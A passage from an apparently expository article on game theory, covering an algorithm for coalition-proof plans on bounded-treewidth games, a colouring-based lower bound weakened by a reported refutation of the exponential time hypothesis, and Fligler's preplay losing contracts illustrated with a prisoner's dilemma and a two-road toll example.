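The noise keeps the two from jumping back and forth between extreme choices. Liu and colleagues prove that the plan's largest average gain approaches the minimum, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

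The bags make each choice fast. Each player's payoff depends only on players in some single bag, so the algorithm assigns that player's gains to such a bag. It then works from the leaves of the tree to the root. For each combination of strategies in a bag, it records the best total for that bag and all the bags below it, requiring shared players to have the same strategy in overlapping bags. At the root, it picks the best combination and works back down to find everyone else's strategy.

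If each player has at most *A* strategies, the treewidth is *w* and the algorithm considers *m* coalitions, the running time is proportional to

$$\text{rounds} \times m \times \text{bags} \times A^{\,w+1}.$$

For the 20 players in a line, there are 210 coalitions of one or two players. The other factors, apart from the number of rounds, come to 486, so the product is about 100,000 per round. With coalitions of any size, there are more than a million, so the algorithm is fast only if we also limit which coalitions matter. In their tests on larger games, Liu and colleagues considered coalitions of at most two players and found that the gains left by standard learning methods grew with the size of the game.

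### A lower bound that lost its support

Liu and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could substantially improve the running time by replacing *A* with a smaller number. Their proof encodes the problem of colouring a graph so that neighbouring nodes have different colours. Each node becomes a player who chooses a colour, and each edge gets an extra player who earns 1 if its two ends differ. Each coalition consists of the players at the two ends of an edge and that edge's extra player. A plan that uses a proper colouring leaves no coalition anything to gain, but if no proper colouring exists, every plan leaves some coalition able to gain. A faster algorithm for finding plans would therefore give a faster algorithm for colouring.

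The last step of the argument relied on the strong exponential time hypothesis, which says that no algorithm for the general satisfiability problem is substantially faster than trying every truth assignment. That hypothesis is false because it implies the weaker exponential time hypothesis, and OpenAI announced a refutation of the weaker one on 26 October 2026. The weaker hypothesis says that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

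The lower bound therefore no longer has a proof, and we again don't know whether the running time must grow this fast with the treewidth. This does not affect practical computation for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

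The NP-hardness results, including those on deciding existence and on the smallest-gain criterion, are unaffected because they depend only on P ≠ NP, which remains open. Liu and colleagues also prove that minimising the largest average gain is NP-hard in general, even if only single players can deviate. A plan from which no single player gains is easy to find, but the minimum can be below zero, which means that everyone would lose by deviating. It is hard to find the plan that makes the smallest of these losses as large as possible.

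### Changing the payoffs in advance

If players can sign binding agreements before the game, they may be able to create a strong equilibrium. In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) proposes contracts in which players give up some of their own payoff if they choose certain strategies. The lost payoff does not go to anyone else.

In Fligler's example, two suspects each get 10 if neither confesses and 6 if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect gets 11 and the other gets 1. Confessing is better by 1 if the other stays silent and by 5 if the other confesses, so a penalty of more than 5 for confessing makes silence better in both cases. With a penalty of 6, a lone confessor gets 5 and two confessors get 0 each. Both suspects then stay silent, so neither incurs the penalty.

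The same calculation works for any number of players. Each strategy other than cooperation carries a penalty slightly larger than the most a player could gain by choosing it instead of cooperating. Cooperation is then every player's dominant strategy, so it is the only Nash equilibrium. This alone does not make the equilibrium strong, since road *a* is also dominant in the two-road game. Fligler therefore also requires that no other outcome has a higher total payoff, and considers prisoner's dilemmas that remain prisoner's dilemmas when any group's strategies are restricted. In these games, cooperation becomes the only strong equilibrium, even if members of a coalition can compensate each other.

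If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, each player has good reason to sign. Fligler calls signing strictly dominant, but it is only weakly dominant, because a signature makes no difference if somebody else refuses.

In the two-road game, a contract of this kind amounts to a toll on road *a*. A driver always saves exactly 1 by taking *a*, so a toll of 2 is enough to make *b* the better choice. With the toll, *b* costs a driver 3 and *a* costs 4 if the other driver is on *a*, while *b* costs 1 and *a* costs 2 if the other is on *b*. Both drivers take *b*, pay no toll and have a cost of 1 each. No coalition can gain by deviating, because any driver who switches to *a* has a cost of at least 2.

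The toll requires someone who can see which road each driver takes and make them pay, so two drivers who can only make promises to each other cannot create it.
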